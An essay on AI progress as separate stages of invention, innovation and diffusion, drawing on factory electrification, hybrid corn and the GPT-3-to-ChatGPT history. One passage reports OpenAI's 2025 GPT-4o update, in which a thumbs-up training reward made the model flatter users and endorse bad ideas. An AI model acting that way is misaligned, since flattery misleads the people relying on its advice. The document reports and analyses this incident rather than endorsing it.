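# Invention, Innovation and Diffusion as Separate Stages of AI Progress

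## The three stages and why their speeds might differ

A new technique comes to affect society in three stages. In invention, somebody works out how to do something new. In innovation, somebody turns the technique into a product that other people can use. In diffusion, the product spreads while people and organisations rearrange their work around it. Economists often trace this division to Joseph Schumpeter. It became prominent in the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) in April 2025, when the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because AI methods, applications and adoption each move on their own timescale.

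Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. Both are general-purpose technologies, meaning that many sectors use them and build further inventions on them. Narayanan and Kapoor chose the word to oppose a view of AI as something like a separate species, whose abilities alone would determine what happens to everyone else.

### Definitions and a running example

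Narayanan and Kapoor use "invention" to mean the development of new AI methods that improve what AI can do. Their example is the large language model, which learns from huge quantities of text to produce text of its own. Innovation is the development of products and applications that consumers and businesses can use. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption spreads and deepens. In *The New "Normal"*, the legal scholar Paul Ohm (2026) illustrates these terms with an example from law. A new version of a language model is an invention, a better legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers.

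These definitions differ from everyday usage, in which any new model counts as an innovation. Here, a laboratory that trains a stronger model has invented something, while a small firm that builds a good application on last year's model has innovated without inventing anything.

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor restated the scheme in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, this time with four steps. They observe that people who deploy AI in companies already know that developing a technology differs from spreading it, so the framework splits each half again. Development divides into models and products. Diffusion divides into what individuals must learn and what organisations, industries and laws must change. This last step, usually called adaptation, often takes collective action. They separate the two halves of diffusion because user habits tend to change slowly but predictably,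 while reforming a rigid institution may take almost any length of time. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising have become clear.

Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, which share the essay's title, illustrate all four steps with one example. The method is the language model, and the product is an AI code editor, a program in which a model helps to write software. The early adopters are individuals who use such an editor to make simple apps, and the adaptation is "extreme personalization".

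Narayanan explained that last phrase in 2025 in a conversation with the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly. A company that sells business software today builds one program, and thousands of clients adapt their working habits to fit it. If a written request were enough to generate a complex program, it would make little sense to sell everyone the same one. Developers would instead work with each client to generate software for a particular team, or perhaps a particular person. Narayanan expects this change to take decades and says it has "little to do with the rate of AI capability improvement". His example assumes the technology already exists, so the remaining time is spent working out what a software company is for.

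### The speed limits

In this framework, a speed limit is a constraint that caps how fast one stage can move, regardless of how fast the others move. Narayanan's slides list at least one for every step.

| Step | Running example | Speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Methods (invention) | Large language models | Herding around popular ideas |
| Products (innovation) | AI code editor | The last mile; the gap between capability and reliability; slow feedback from users |
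| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Learning curves; safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisational change; laws and norms |

Herding is the tendency of researchers to crowd around whatever already works. The number of AI papers doubles in under two years, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that volume measures progress. The field neglected neural networks for decades, and a single design, the transformer, has dominated for most of the last ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an analysis of more than a billion citations by Johan Chu and James Evans, who found that new ideas break through less easily in fields that publish more. The essay's conclusion depends less on herding than on the other limits. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that rejects the essay's conclusions, quotes the herding argument at length in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*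 and partly concedes it, agreeing that conformity could stall AI research, as it could stall anything else.

At the product step, the last mile is the work of turning a general ability into a tool that does one particular job. Part of the difficulty is knowledge that nobody has written down. *Lab vs. Life*, an exposition that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, gives the example of "how we do things here", the details of each workplace that a model cannot learn by reading. The other part is the capability-reliability gap, the difference between what a system can do sometimes and what it does dependably. Narayanan told O'Reilly that people expect software to behave the same way every time and language models do not, which is why some AI product launches have gone badly.

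Early adopters then have to discover what the product is good for, which habits to change and which risks to avoid. This can be slow even when many people use the product. Narayanan cites a survey finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet the tools accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. Where mistakes have serious consequences, safety adds to the delay. In earlier work, the Princeton researchers compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical models. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, the researchers say modern methods such as transformers were "nowhere to be found".

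Adaptation has the longest delays, and the standard historical example is factory electrification. The September 2025 guide adds that earlier software has already sped up much of what AI speeds up now, so the slow part of a process tends to be something else, often regulation. It also argues that in competitive fields such as law and scientific research, higher productivity may simply lead each side to produce more to keep up with the other, with little benefit to society even if adoption is complete.

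### Three claims that travel together

People who invoke the stages usually make three claims, each of which needs separate evidence: the stages are distinct, they come in a fixed order, and the pace of the later ones depends little on the pace of invention.

The three stages are clearly distinct. Training a model, designing an editor and persuading a firm to reorganise are different activities, done mostly by different people, and they may advance at different speeds.

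The order of the stages is more doubtful, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not treat it as strict. The diagram in the essay does run from left to right, like what historians of technology call the linear model of innovation, a one-way sequence from research to product to spread. But one of Narayanan's slides is headed "Adoption puts a speed limit on innovation". The reasoning is that AI has already learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, so developers need people to use their products before they can improve them, as with self-driving cars. *Lab vs. Life* describes later steps as needing progress in earlier ones, which in turn can advance only with feedback from the later ones.

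The forecast of slow impact depends on the stages being independent, so that speeding up one does not speed up the others. Suppose, for illustration, that a new method takes two years to develop, a product three, user learning five, and the adaptation of firms and laws twenty, one after another. The full effect arrives after thirty years. If only invention takes half as long, the effect arrives after twenty-nine years, so impact remains slow even though methods develop faster. But suppose the better method also makes the product more dependable and easier to learn, and helps firms redesign their work, so that each later step takes half as long too. The effect then arrives after fifteen years, although the stages are just as distinct and come in the same order.

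If inventors need to learn from users, slow adoption also slows invention, so methods cannot advance quickly for long while their impact lags. Narayanan and Kapoor rest their case on this feedback loop, but in a passage that the AI Futures Project reproduces, they also say that their case applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". The claim that methods depend on feedback from users is compatible with the claim that impact can stay slow however fast methods improve, but each needs its own evidence. A burst of progress inside laboratories would count against the first claim but not the second.

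Independence is also more plausible at some steps than at others. Unreliability is partly a fault of the model, so a better model should narrow the capability-reliability gap. Narayanan and Kapoor partly allow for this in the same quoted passages, granting that language models have made a translation program almost trivial to build. But they deny that the trend extends to consequential uses where errors can do serious harm and simulation is difficult. Better models could shorten or lengthen learning curves, since a more capable system may need less skill from its user but each new release gives the user something else to learn. Their position looks strongest on laws and norms, because it is not obvious how a better model would make a legislature act faster.

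In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor restate the core of their thesis, which is that a long causal chain runs from better AI to its effects on society, and that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when laboratories develop it. They describe the thesis as "almost tautological" to many readers and as "a very weak claim". They say they state it anyway because people who expect superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) reject it, and each camp finds its own worldview obvious.

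But a long chain can still be quick. The forecast of decades also depends on a premise from the same guide, that improvements in capability will not overcome the barriers to diffusion. This is a substantial empirical claim, and it could be false. The two also accept its unusual consequence that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough tomorrow should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. Evidence for or against their view has to come from what happens after a model exists.

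### The 2026 position and the case against it

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) announced a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, and set out four theses for it. The first is that advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology. The second is that human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities will. The third is that institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform. The fourth is that society should defend itself against AI risks in many ways, of which making models safe is only one and resilience is the most neglected.

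Kapoor and colleagues place themselves on a chart with two axes, one for taking AI's potential seriously and one for taking the later bottlenecks seriously. People in one corner think superintelligence will remove the bottlenecks, a view Kapoor and colleagues attribute to many heads of AI companies and to some of the industry's fiercest critics. People in the opposite corner treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously. In their example, a sceptic may be right that AI will speed up drug discovery without speeding up clinical trials, but they would then ask whether testing could also go faster, for instance through simulation or redesigned regulatory procedures.

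The statement makes the speed limits look less fixed. Better models may not raise them much, but deliberate reform might. The tone on recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research and so improves itself, has also changed. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor said they discussed it little because improving a system's design could not remove bottlenecks outside the system. They admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. Kapoor and colleagues now put measuring progress towards it first on their research agenda, though they still doubt the forecasts that rest on it.

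The AI Futures Project's reply is the fullest statement of the contrary view. The group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. Its members make several arguments against different parts of the framework.

One objection is that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, whereas the essay draws its evidence of slow diffusion from hospitals and courts, which are among the most cautious buyers. Grok, a chatbot on the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update in 2025, and millions of people kept using it once it returned. The AI Futures Project adds that AI is so general, and in some ways so like a person, that it fits into existing work much as a paralegal or a staffer would. An employee can start using it without a purchasing committee, sometimes against company policy. This directly challenges the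 claim that the stages are independent, since it makes ease of adoption depend on the technology's own abilities. The group's figures support the argument only in part. A survey in which 51% of government employees use AI daily or several times a week is good evidence that people adopt it quickly, but it shows little about how much their agencies have changed.

A more radical argument is that wide diffusion may not matter. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the adopters that matter are the AI laboratories, the government and the military. Laboratories face little regulation and know how to use AI, so the usual barriers hardly apply to them. Once they have superintelligence, the *AI 2027* group argues, they can use it to overcome the other bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. The group acknowledges higher barriers in industry, where factories would need robots and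 refitting, but thinks AI's help would make it possible to overcome them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that many limits on the power of AI systems are, and should be, external to those systems. Neither side has much evidence, because both are predicting how institutions would fare against a kind of system that nobody has yet deployed.

Economists have begun to model the research part of the dispute. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* models growth with two reinforcing loops. In the technological loop, research and automation in one sector raise the productivity of research in others. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Diminishing returns counteract these loops, since new ideas get harder to find. Growth becomes faster than exponential if the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns. The technological loop could operate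 within a few research organisations, but the economic loop depends on output, so it presumably needs customers who adopt products and find them worth paying for.

The two camps disagree less about existing systems than their titles suggest. In 2025 they published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Its central concept is "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning systems that learn, adapt and coordinate at least as well as top humans and can do virtually everything humans do, faster and more cheaply. Both camps broadly expect AI to behave as a normal technology and spread fairly gradually until strong AGI arrives, although the *AI 2027* side adds that AI might stop behaving this way somewhat earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if developers build and deploy strong AGI within a decade, their view will have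 failed or stopped being useful. They do not expect this, because they think such a system could emerge only through long contact with the real world and feedback from use. Their claim that the stages move at independent speeds therefore applies only to the period before strong AGI, which they expect to be long.

### Four questions for any case

Up to that boundary, the claims can be tested against the history of particular technologies. Four questions narrow the disagreements enough that a single case can provide evidence about them.

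1. Which stage was the bottleneck? It is the one where faster progress would have brought the effect forward most. The answer may change during the life of a technology, and a long delay does not identify the cause by itself.
2. Did later stages feed back into earlier ones? If users' experience reshaped the product, or the method underneath it, the fixed order fails for that case, and slow adoption may have delayed invention too.
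3. Did better models speed up the later stages? This is the test of independence. For a technology older than AI, the equivalent is a better version of the underlying machine. A capable model that sat unused for years supports independence, while a jump in useful adoption soon after a better model arrived counts against it, unless a new price or a new product explains the jump.
4. How many adopters did the effect need? Higher productivity across a whole economy requires millions of people to change how they work. A mathematical proof may require one research group, and a faster AI laboratory requires only the laboratory.

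## Factory electrification: a forty-year lag and its causes

American factories began running machines on electric motors in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison started selling electricity, but their productivity did not surge until the 1920s. The forecast that AI will take decades to change the economy relies heavily on this delay. The economic historian Paul David made it famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which compared the computer with the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity. Much of the engineering detail comes from Warren Devine, an energy analyst who reconstructed the change from technical journals of the time, and the figures below come from his *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*.

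| Year | Electric motors' share of power capacity for driving machines | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 127 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electric motors went from a twentieth of factory power to more than half, but output per hour rose by only 28%. Over the next ten years, it rose by 72%. Most of the productivity gain was still to come in 1919, so the spread of motors alone would have overstated how far the change had progressed.

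A broader measure, total factor productivity, compares output with labour and capital combined. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that it grew in manufacturing by less than 1% a year for some three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so a few exceptional industries cannot explain the surge, which required thousands of firms to change how they worked.

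### What the motor changed

In a steam-powered factory, one central engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried power down to the machines. The whole network turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use. A broken shaft could stop an entire room. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order the work required.

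The first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. In some textile mills a single motor drove more than a thousand looms. During the 1890s some manufacturers moved to group drive, in which each cluster of machines had its own motor and a shorter shaft. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, puts energy at only 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so the saving came to less than 1% of total cost.

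The larger gains came with unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor and did away with the shafts. Unit drive was hard to justify on energy and equipment costs alone. Each motor had to handle its own machine's peak load, so a factory often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as under group drive. But managers could arrange machines in the order of the work. Overhead cranes could move materials through the space that shafts and belts had filled, and a fault stopped one machine instead of a whole department. Buildings could be lighter because the roof no longer had to carry the shafts, and a growing firm could extend them without rebuilding its power system.

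In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a Columbia University professor, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30%, or even more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power. Enthusiasts probably made up a large part of the audience at engineering meetings where such claims were made, so the average factory may have gained less. But even a gain one-tenth as large as those reported would have been worth more than the whole saving on coal.

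### Why it took so long

Slow understanding explains only part of the delay. In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding was already urging factories to distribute power by wire instead of by shaft, and engineering societies debated unit drive from 1895. Yet unit drive did not become the usual method until after the First World War.

David attributed the lag mainly to "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants" (quoted in Pethokoukis 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*). Firms building from scratch had more freedom. In 1897, the Keating Wheel Company put up a factory with workshops in six wings, a layout that would have been very awkward to power with shafts and belts. By contrast, a shoe factory in Maine still ran on a motor-driven line shaft in 1962.

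Many factories also lacked cheap power. In 1909 manufacturers generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity. By 1919 utilities powered 57% of motor capacity, because steam turbines and long-distance transmission had made large power stations economical. Small firms that could not afford a generator could now buy electricity.

The design of the machines was a further obstacle. In 1904 most machine tools still had the pulleys and drive shafts of the belt era, and one engineer called for "a complete re-design". A 1928 textbook still described only a trend towards building the motor into the tool. Alternating-current motors were cheaper and simpler than direct-current motors, but their speed was hard to vary. That mattered less once factories began to buy specialised machines that ran at nearly constant speed.

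Finally, someone had to work out the details of electrification for each kind of factory, and David stresses how long it took to train enough architects and engineers to do this. Utilities tried to speed up the process. Detroit Edison announced in 1905 that it would lend motors to manufacturers and install them free of charge because, as Devine observes, conversion did not automatically raise productivity.

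At first, the bottleneck was largely in the product stage, in the supply of cheap power and suitable machine tools. By 1919, when motors already provided half of all drive power, it was mostly in rebuilding and reorganising factories. This complicates using the case as a precedent for AI, because the forty years included a good deal of invention and product development. Turbines and better motors sped up adoption, and users' demands helped reshape the tools. The history supports the claim that adaptation is slow, but not the stronger claim that better technology leaves the pace of adoption unchanged.

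The surge of the 1920s also had causes unrelated to electricity. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and David and Wright find that industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to use labour better, and the investment boom paid for new plants. In Britain, where the same technology spread quickly between the wars, manufacturing productivity growth rose only from 0.6% to 1.9% a year.

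### The logistic curve

Economists often describe the spread of a technology with an S-shaped logistic curve:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Here A(t) is the share of potential users who have adopted by time t, and K is the ceiling, the share who will ever adopt. r is the speed of adoption, and t0 is when adoption reaches half the ceiling.

A useful measure of speed is the time adoption takes to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. At 10%, the denominator equals 10, so e^(−r(t − t0)) = 9 and t = t0 − (ln 9)/r. At 90%, the exponential equals 1/9, so t = t0 + (ln 9)/r. The time between them is 2(ln 9)/r, or about 4.4/r.

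The spread of electric motors in factories roughly fits a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% that passes through 5% in 1899 and 78% in 1929. On a logistic curve, ln(A/(K − A)) rises by r every year, where A is the share and K is the ceiling. It rises from −2.94 to 1.27 over these thirty years, so r is about 0.14 and the climb from 10% to 90% takes about 31 years. The curve predicts about 94% for 1939, but the true share was 86%, so either the ceiling was lower than 100% or the spread slowed down.

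Much of the dispute over AI is about whether better models raise r, the growth rate of adoption, or K, its ceiling. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept a higher K, since a more capable system is useful for more kinds of work, but their forecast depends on r staying low. The AI Futures Project is in effect arguing for a higher r when it says that AI slots into a workplace much as a new employee would. If r doubled to 0.28, the climb from a tenth to nine-tenths of the ceiling would take about 16 years instead of 31. Doubling K from 40% to 80% of firms would double the number of adopters at every date, but the climb would still take 31 years.

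A higher ceiling, K, and a faster adoption rate, r, are hard to tell apart while adoption is under way. The curve is steepest at t0, where its slope is rK/4, so doubling either r or K doubles the peak rate at which new users arrive. A rush of customers after a better model comes out is therefore compatible with either explanation. Distinguishing them requires evidence about the ceiling or about how fast similar groups approach it.

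### Corn, and two centuries of other technologies

The economist Zvi Griliches had that kind of evidence for hybrid corn, a crossbred seed that reached American farmers in commercial quantities in the 1930s. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), he fitted a logistic curve for each state and many smaller districts and asked why the curves differed. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960) explains the differences in plainer terms.

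Limited supply caused some of the delay. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and good ones for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s, so southern farmers could hardly have adopted them sooner. Once seed was available, profit largely determined how fast farmers switched. Hybrids yielded 15 to 20% more almost everywhere, which meant many more bushels per acre on good land than on poor land, and farmers on good land switched faster. Griliches reasoned that a large advantage takes less time to notice than a small one. Profit also affected the ceiling on adoption, which was close to 100% in most of the Corn Belt but only about 30 to 60% in the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota. He added that better hybrids would raise the ceiling.

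If AI spreads the way hybrid corn did, a new AI model that makes adoption more profitable should raise both the rate of adoption (r) and its ceiling (K). In his 1998 introduction to *R&D and Productivity*, Griliches recalls being unhappy with a curve in which adoption depends only on time. In an appendix to his thesis on corn, he had tried an alternative in which adoption depends directly on profitability, which rises as the technology gets better and cheaper.

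A farmer could try hybrid corn seed on part of a field, with the same land and equipment, and compare the harvests. Almost none planted their whole crop with it the first time. Such a trial resembles an office worker trying a chatbot more than a firm redesigning its departments, so the corn evidence is strongest for individual adoption and weak for organizational adaptation.

The programmer Kent Beck draws a different lesson from the same history. He argues that success stories from peers do more than better models to spread AI coding tools. Griliches tested one social measure, farmers' standard of living, and it did not explain why some states adopted faster than others. He still thought social factors affected which individuals adopted first. Peers may well determine who tries a tool early, but how fast everyone else follows depends on the size of the benefit.

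Comparisons across many technologies suggest that adoption lags have become shorter. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 47 years after their invention, with shorter lags for newer ones. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extend this work to 31 technologies and 139 countries. They estimate that the lag averaged 41 years overall, 49 for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks.

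These averages resemble the American factory's forty years only by coincidence. An adoption lag here is the time a technology takes to arrive in a country, so it affects when the curve starts but doesn't measure r or K. Some of the shortest lags should also be treated with caution. The 4G figures count people within range of a network, whether or not they use it, and a technology launched in 2009 cannot show a lag of more than 14 years in data that end in 2023. Some recent technologies have been slow to arrive, with average lags of 56 years for solar power and 37 for electric cars.

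Technologies now arrive sooner, but intensive use has often lagged far behind. Fink and colleagues find that developing economies use technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones. Among technologies invented before 1990, the gap was wider for newer ones. The gap narrowed only for later mobile networks.

### Does the comparison hold for software?

David wrote about electricity because computers seemed to be repeating its history. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, a puzzle now known as the Solow paradox. American labour productivity had grown by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973. From 1979 to 1997 it grew by 1.2% a year, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. David replied that it was too early to judge. About as much time had passed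 between Edison's lamp and 1900 as between the first microprocessor and 1990, and in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of factory power.

Productivity growth picked up in the later 1990s, which made David look prescient. David and Wright nevertheless warn against using the history of electrification to predict the course of computers. They accept that it gives a reason to be patient with computers, but deny that it shows a productivity surge must come, or when, because the path depends on business and policy decisions that nobody has yet made.

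Lawrence Summers, the Harvard economist, objected that firms in the middle of a reorganisation should need more workers, because they have to run the old system while they build the new one, yet employment among American men aged 25 to 54 was falling. An article from the World Economic Forum (2015) answers that firms would need more workers only if the new technology takes a lot of labour to install relative to the jobs it eliminates. This answer defends the analogy but weakens it, since it implies that computers may differ from electric motors in this respect. It also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because slow productivity growth could mean either hidden investment, the idea behind the productivity J-curve, or a technology that does not help much.

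AI software avoids two of the main causes of the forty-year delay, because it reaches users over existing networks and a firm can start using it without a new building. Firms still have to redesign jobs and find people who know how to do so. This work includes invention by users, which economists call co-invention. No one has measured how much of the forty years this work alone accounted for, so we cannot infer from the history whether the equivalent work for AI will take five years or thirty.

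In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) expects AI to bring benefits sooner than earlier general-purpose technologies did, because computing raised productivity much faster than steam. He still thinks the full benefits will require new kinds of organisation. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Lee Vinsel (2026), who studies technology adoption, sees nothing unusual so far in how people are taking up generative AI. He argues that most people still wait until a tool is clearly useful, and that learning this from early adopters takes time.

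Learning to use a new technology can go faster for later adopters. Britain built most of its national power grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as America's. David and Wright attribute this quick catch-up to Britain's position as a follower, which let it adopt a developed system without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. Within the United States, Henry Ford's openness about his production methods helped other manufacturers copy them during the 1920s. A company that discovers how to reorganise itself around AI may have good commercial reasons to be less open.

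## From GPT-3 to ChatGPT: does invention come first?

Manufacturers' demands helped to reshape machine tools while electric motors were still spreading, so the stages overlapped even in that slow case. They also seem to have overlapped in the faster case of ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. OpenAI had described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), thirty months earlier, in May 2020. In between, customers used GPT-3 and its successors, and OpenAI trained new models partly on what those customers typed.

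### Customers before a finished product

In June 2020 OpenAI began selling outside developers access to GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API). A developer's program sent in text, and the model returned a continuation. OpenAI designed the service for general use and left customers to find uses for it. It wrote at the time that the income would help pay for its research. Most early users had to apply through a waitlist. The list began with OpenAI's own employees, so people they knew were overrepresented.

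GPT-3 was awkward to use because OpenAI had trained it to predict the next piece of text on a web page rather than to do what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) illustrate the problem with a hand-picked example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, while their own model, InstructGPT, began the story.

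To make InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 further in three steps. The contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained a separate "reward model" to predict the rankings. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

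P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. In the last step, the researchers used reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error, to train the language model to give answers with high scores.

This procedure needed prompts that resembled real requests, and at first OpenAI had too few. Customers seldom gave GPT-3 plain instructions, presumably because it followed them badly, so the contractors had to write the first prompts themselves. They based some on the plans people had described when they asked to join the waitlist. OpenAI then put early versions of InstructGPT on the Playground, a web page where customers could try models, and collected the prompts they entered there. It told customers that it might use their data for training, and left out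 data from their finished applications.

The final training sets were small. The first step used about 13,000 prompts and the second about 33,000, both from a mix of customers and contractors. The 31,000 prompts in the last step all came from customers.

### What the customers contributed

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with only 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That figure fell to 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 carefully chosen examples to imitate, so skilled users could already get some of the benefit by writing better prompts. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3.

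The additional training for the largest InstructGPT used less than 2% as much computing as training GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues measure computing in petaflop/s-days, the work done in a day by a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 of these units, while InstructGPT's imitation step took 4.9 and its reinforcement learning took 60.

Customers supplied many of the questions used to teach the model to follow instructions, but contractors wrote the example answers and ranked the model's outputs, following guidelines from OpenAI's researchers. Learning from human preferences was also older than the product. Researchers had developed the technique on simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to summarising text.

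Customers mainly contributed information about what people wanted from a language model. Academic collections of training tasks were full of classification and question answering, which are easy to grade automatically, but those tasks made up only about 18% of what API customers did. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. To see how much this difference mattered, Ouyang and colleagues trained two more versions of GPT-3 on the public collections FLAN and T0. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

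Some of that advantage came from reinforcement learning, which the FLAN and T0 versions had not undergone. The fairer comparison is with OpenAI's intermediate model, which had only imitated the contractors' answers. That model still won at least 70% of the time against either version, so the choice of training material made a large difference. But the material included prompts written by contractors as well as customers, and the contractors had also written new answers for it. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how much worse InstructGPT would have been if OpenAI had had no customers.

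OpenAI could improve GPT-3 with feedback from a small number of customers. It used at most 200 prompts from each user, and a few tens of thousands of prompts were enough. No company had to reorganise itself around GPT-3 first.

### The chat interface and the money

In January 2022 OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default on its API. ChatGPT followed on 30 November. It ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year, and OpenAI fine-tuned it in much the same way as InstructGPT. The main change was in the data, for which contractors now wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. OpenAI combined these with the InstructGPT data, converted to dialogue. The company released the chatbot for free as a "research preview" and said it wanted to learn from users' feedback.

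Jan Leike, who helped lead the InstructGPT work, told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that the same basic models had been available on the API for almost a year before ChatGPT. By then the product was the bottleneck, an early case of the product overhang discussed in later sections. But in June 2020, a chat window around the original GPT-3 would have given the public a much less dependable assistant, so OpenAI spent part of the thirty months before ChatGPT improving the model.

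Existing customers had given OpenAI only a weak hint that chat would be the successful product. Of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues classified, 8.4% were for chat and 45.6% were for generating text. The chat figure understates the demand, because people can also brainstorm or ask questions in a chat window. The prompts helped OpenAI improve how it served existing uses, but choosing a new form for the product took a separate decision.

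After the launch, money became a second kind of feedback. ChatGPT attracted a huge audience within weeks, and in February 2023 OpenAI introduced a $20-a-month subscription. But sales did not cover the cost of further research. The New York Times reported in September 2024 that OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion that year on revenue of about $3.7 billion. Investors covered the shortfall, and Microsoft had announced a new investment, widely reported as $10 billion, in January 2023, before the subscription existed. Investors funded invention because they expected wide adoption, well before revenue from users could cover the expense.

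A failure in 2025 shows that product use continued to shape training. In April OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and within days users complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that it had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought the new reward had weakened another that had kept flattery in check. Its own tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

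Here the feedback came from users, whereas InstructGPT had relied on contractors. This feedback quickly made the model worse. OpenAI also wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it would have to give this use more attention in its safety work. The company could hardly have learned this from laboratory tests, because the habit developed only after the product became popular.

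### Where the sequence came from

Textbooks often credit the sequence of invention, innovation and diffusion to Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian economist who made innovation central to his theory of capitalism. Some economists call the sequence the "Schumpeterian trilogy". The historian Godin (2013) argues in *Invention, Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation* that this attribution is wrong.

Schumpeter distinguished invention from innovation, but he did not treat invention as the first step towards innovation. He saw invention as an intellectual act "without importance to economic analysis", and innovation as a firm's decision to put something new to use. According to Godin, Schumpeter's sequence started with innovation, continued with imitation by other entrepreneurs, and ended with the effects on the economy, such as booms and adjustment to a new equilibrium. Schumpeter hardly used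 the word "diffusion" and had little to say about how a technology spreads through society, the stage that matters most to Narayanan and Kapoor.

Godin finds the earliest versions of the sequence in anthropology. Nineteenth-century anthropologists asked why distant societies had similar tools, customs and stories. Some thought that human minds everywhere arrive at the same inventions, while others thought that inventions are rare and spread from one people to another. In the 1920s several Americans settled the dispute by putting the two processes in order. Clark Wissler proposed in 1923 that a cultural trait begins with an invention and then diffuses, and in 1928 Roland Dixon added discovery as a stage before invention.

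Economists began producing similar sequences around 1950. Yale Brozen listed invention, innovation and imitation in 1951. In 1953, Rupert Maclaurin proposed a sequence of pure science, invention, innovation, finance and acceptance, and suggested statistics for measuring each step. Edwin Mansfield's 1968 version became the convention. Godin cannot establish whether the economists borrowed the idea from the anthropologists or reached it independently.

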